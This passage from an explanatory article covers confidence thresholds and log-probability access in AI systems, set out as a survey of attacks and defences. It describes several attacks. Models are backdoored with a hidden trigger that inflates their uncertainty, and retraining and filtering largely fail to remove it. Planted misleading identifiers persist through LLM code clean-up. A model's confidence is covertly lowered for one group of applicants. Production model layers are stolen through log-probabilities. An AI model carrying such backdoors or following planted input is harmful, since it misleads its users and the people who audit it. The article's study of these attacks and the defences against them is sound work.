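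Another defence is to compare the value with a fact that the attacker can't change. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does this for software agents that schedule machine repairs. An engine's remaining life can't increase from one flight to the next, so the system refers the case to a person if the estimate rises. In tests on jet-engine data, this and related checks reduced from 53% to 5% the share of readings on which a hidden attack could make a healthy engine seem worn out. The system's score measures physical plausibility, not output likelihood. The shop could similarly compare a generated weight with the weight on the courier's scales.

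### Right values pushed below the threshold

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, demonstrated the opposite harm by tampering with four open models so that a hidden signal in the question made them spread their probability almost evenly over the possible answers. The attack was meant to keep the preferred answer the same. Without the signal, the models behaved normally, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the tampering.

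The attack succeeded on at least 97% of test questions with each model, but Zeng and colleagues counted any increase in uncertainty as a success. They did not measure how many right answers would have fallen below a particular threshold. The number would probably be high, because an even spread over six options gives each a probability of only 0.17. They tested only multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on free text.

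The researchers tried three defences on one of the models, Mistral-7B, with little effect. Further training on clean data left the attack's success rate at 100%, filtering suspicious words from the question reduced it to 98%, and removing a fifth of the model's parameters reduced it to 77%. A team that downloads a model should therefore consider who published it, as well as how it scores on tests.

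In Li and colleagues' experiment, false claims on web pages also lowered the probability of the right button in 87% to 99% of the cases that a model had answered correctly on the clean page, including many where the model still chose that button. Under such an attack, a strict threshold would withhold some of those right answers and still let confident errors through.

For a single product, leaving a value blank is a safer failure than giving a wrong one, but many blanks are expensive. If an attack raises the share of blanks from 30% to 90% and each blank costs 1 euro, a shop that processes 1,000 products a day loses an extra 600 euros a day.

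This kind of attack suddenly raises the share withheld, which is easy to notice if the normal share is low and stable. Arunkumar and colleagues found that keeping the normal share low and stable depends on careful calibration. They aimed to refer no more than 5% of normal readings to a person, but a threshold calibrated on individual readings referred 14% in one data set, because consecutive readings from an engine are very similar. Calibrating on complete engine histories reduced the overall share to 2.7%. A 5% target requires at least 19 histories.

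### Misleading names that survive a clean-up

Attackers can also plant misleading names in program code. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for readable versions of two JavaScript programs deliberately made hard to read. The misleading names in these programs included `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart.

The wrong names appeared in the cleaned-up code in every ordinary run. They also remained in all 12 runs of a test with four prompts, most of which asked the model to check the names and one of which warned that they might be adversarial. In 15 of 17 runs on one program, the model described the force correctly in a comment but kept the wrong name in the code. The wrong names appeared less often when the model was asked to write a program from scratch. `attraction` then appeared in one run out of five, and the second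 program contained no planted names.

Guzmán Lorenzo didn't measure likelihood, so the study doesn't show whether a threshold would have caught the wrong names. A name that already appears in the input is easy to copy and may well have a high likelihood, but this hasn't been tested. The study covers two short programs and mainly one model, which newer models have since replaced.

Because the comments were correct, the tool could instead trigger the fallback when a name contradicts its comment. If the comment describes repulsion but the name is `attraction`, the tool could use a neutral name such as `v29` until someone resolves the contradiction. The tool would need to compare names with comments separately, since a general review may not be enough. In three trials, a fresh copy of Opus reviewed the readable code and noticed wrong names in two, but it never fully corrected the code.

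### Faked uncertainty

The owner of a system can misuse a threshold too. A bank that wants to avoid certain customers could train its model to be unsure about them and send their applications to a slow manual review. It could then present the delay as caution, without formally rejecting anyone.

In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's confidence can be deliberately lowered for a chosen group while its accuracy stays high. In one test, they lowered a credit model's confidence for applicants under 35 with low credit scores who were seeking home improvement loans. This group made up 2% of the cases. The model's accuracy stayed at about 92% overall and 94% within the group, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

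Calibration reveals the manipulation, because the model is right for these applicants far more often than its confidence implies. Rabanser and colleagues propose a check that an outside auditor can run without seeing the model.

1. The bank commits to one version of its model with a cryptographic seal, so it can't substitute another version later.
2. The auditor supplies test cases with known outcomes.
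3. The bank runs the sealed model on these cases and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did the calculation correctly without disclosing the model.
4. The proof also sorts the cases by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each range. The model passes only if every difference is below a published limit.

Measuring calibration error in each score range matters because a small group of scores hardly affects the average. In the credit test, the overall error rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%, but it was 11% in the range where the manipulated scores fell.

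The check took 0.4 seconds per case for the credit model, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For a model that predicts age from photographs, the check would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000. It would presumably take much longer for large language models.

The auditor's cases also have to include the people the bank wants to avoid, or the auditor will miss the manipulation. A failed check doesn't prove bad intent, since models that nobody has manipulated can also be underconfident, as GPT-4.1 was on drug labels. The proof covers only the scores, so an auditor would also need to check that the bank applies the same threshold to everyone.

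### Memorised secrets

High likelihood can be a reason to withhold a password, access key or private address. Public code contains real passwords and keys that programmers left there by mistake, and a code model can memorise them during training. If a developer types `api_key =`, the most likely continuation may be somebody else's key.

A copied key is easy to recognise from its likelihood. If a key consists of 20 characters chosen at random from 64, nobody who hasn't seen it can guess each character with a probability above 1/64, or about 0.016. A model that writes a random-looking key with a geometric mean probability of 0.95 per character has therefore probably copied it from its training data or from the file the developer has open, yet every threshold discussed so far would accept the key.

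Chow's rule doesn't fit a tool that fills in API keys, because it assumes that a correct value does no harm. A real key could give a stranger access to someone's account, which a made-up key that doesn't work can't do. The expected harm rises with the model's certainty, so the tool should write a placeholder such as `YOUR_API_KEY` when the model is sure.

Likelihood alone can't determine whether to output a generated password or key or a placeholder, because models also memorise harmless sample keys from tutorials. It is safer to insert a placeholder wherever the code needs a password or key, regardless of likelihood. Developers can test a code model for memorisation by adding invented keys to its training data and checking whether the trained model gives them a much higher likelihood than similar keys that were not in the data.

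### Who provides log-probabilities, and why access is limited

A likelihood threshold also requires a provider that returns log-probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tested the models available through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 60 providers. Only 23% of the models they could reach returned log-probabilities, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These included all the xAI models, several from OpenAI, including the GPT-4.1 series, and versions of open models such as Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral. The providers that *LLM-FACETS* listed in 2026 fit this pattern. Access can differ between models from the same company. GPT-5, for example, returned no log-probabilities in the tests of CONSTRUCT. A team that runs an open model on its own computers always has access to log-probabilities.

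Providers have a security reason to limit access to a model's token scores. In its last step, a language model converts a list of a few thousand internal numbers into a score for each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Because all the scores come from this shorter list, someone who collects enough of them can work out the list's length and much of how the conversion works.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, apart from some mathematical ambiguity, for less than $20. Their attack combined log-probabilities with a setting that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. One layer is a small part of a model, but it reveals design details that companies keep secret, and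 later attacks might recover more. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them.

A provider can therefore restrict log-probabilities at any time. Software that relies on them should record a missing score as missing instead of substituting a number, as Kizito's language Turn does.
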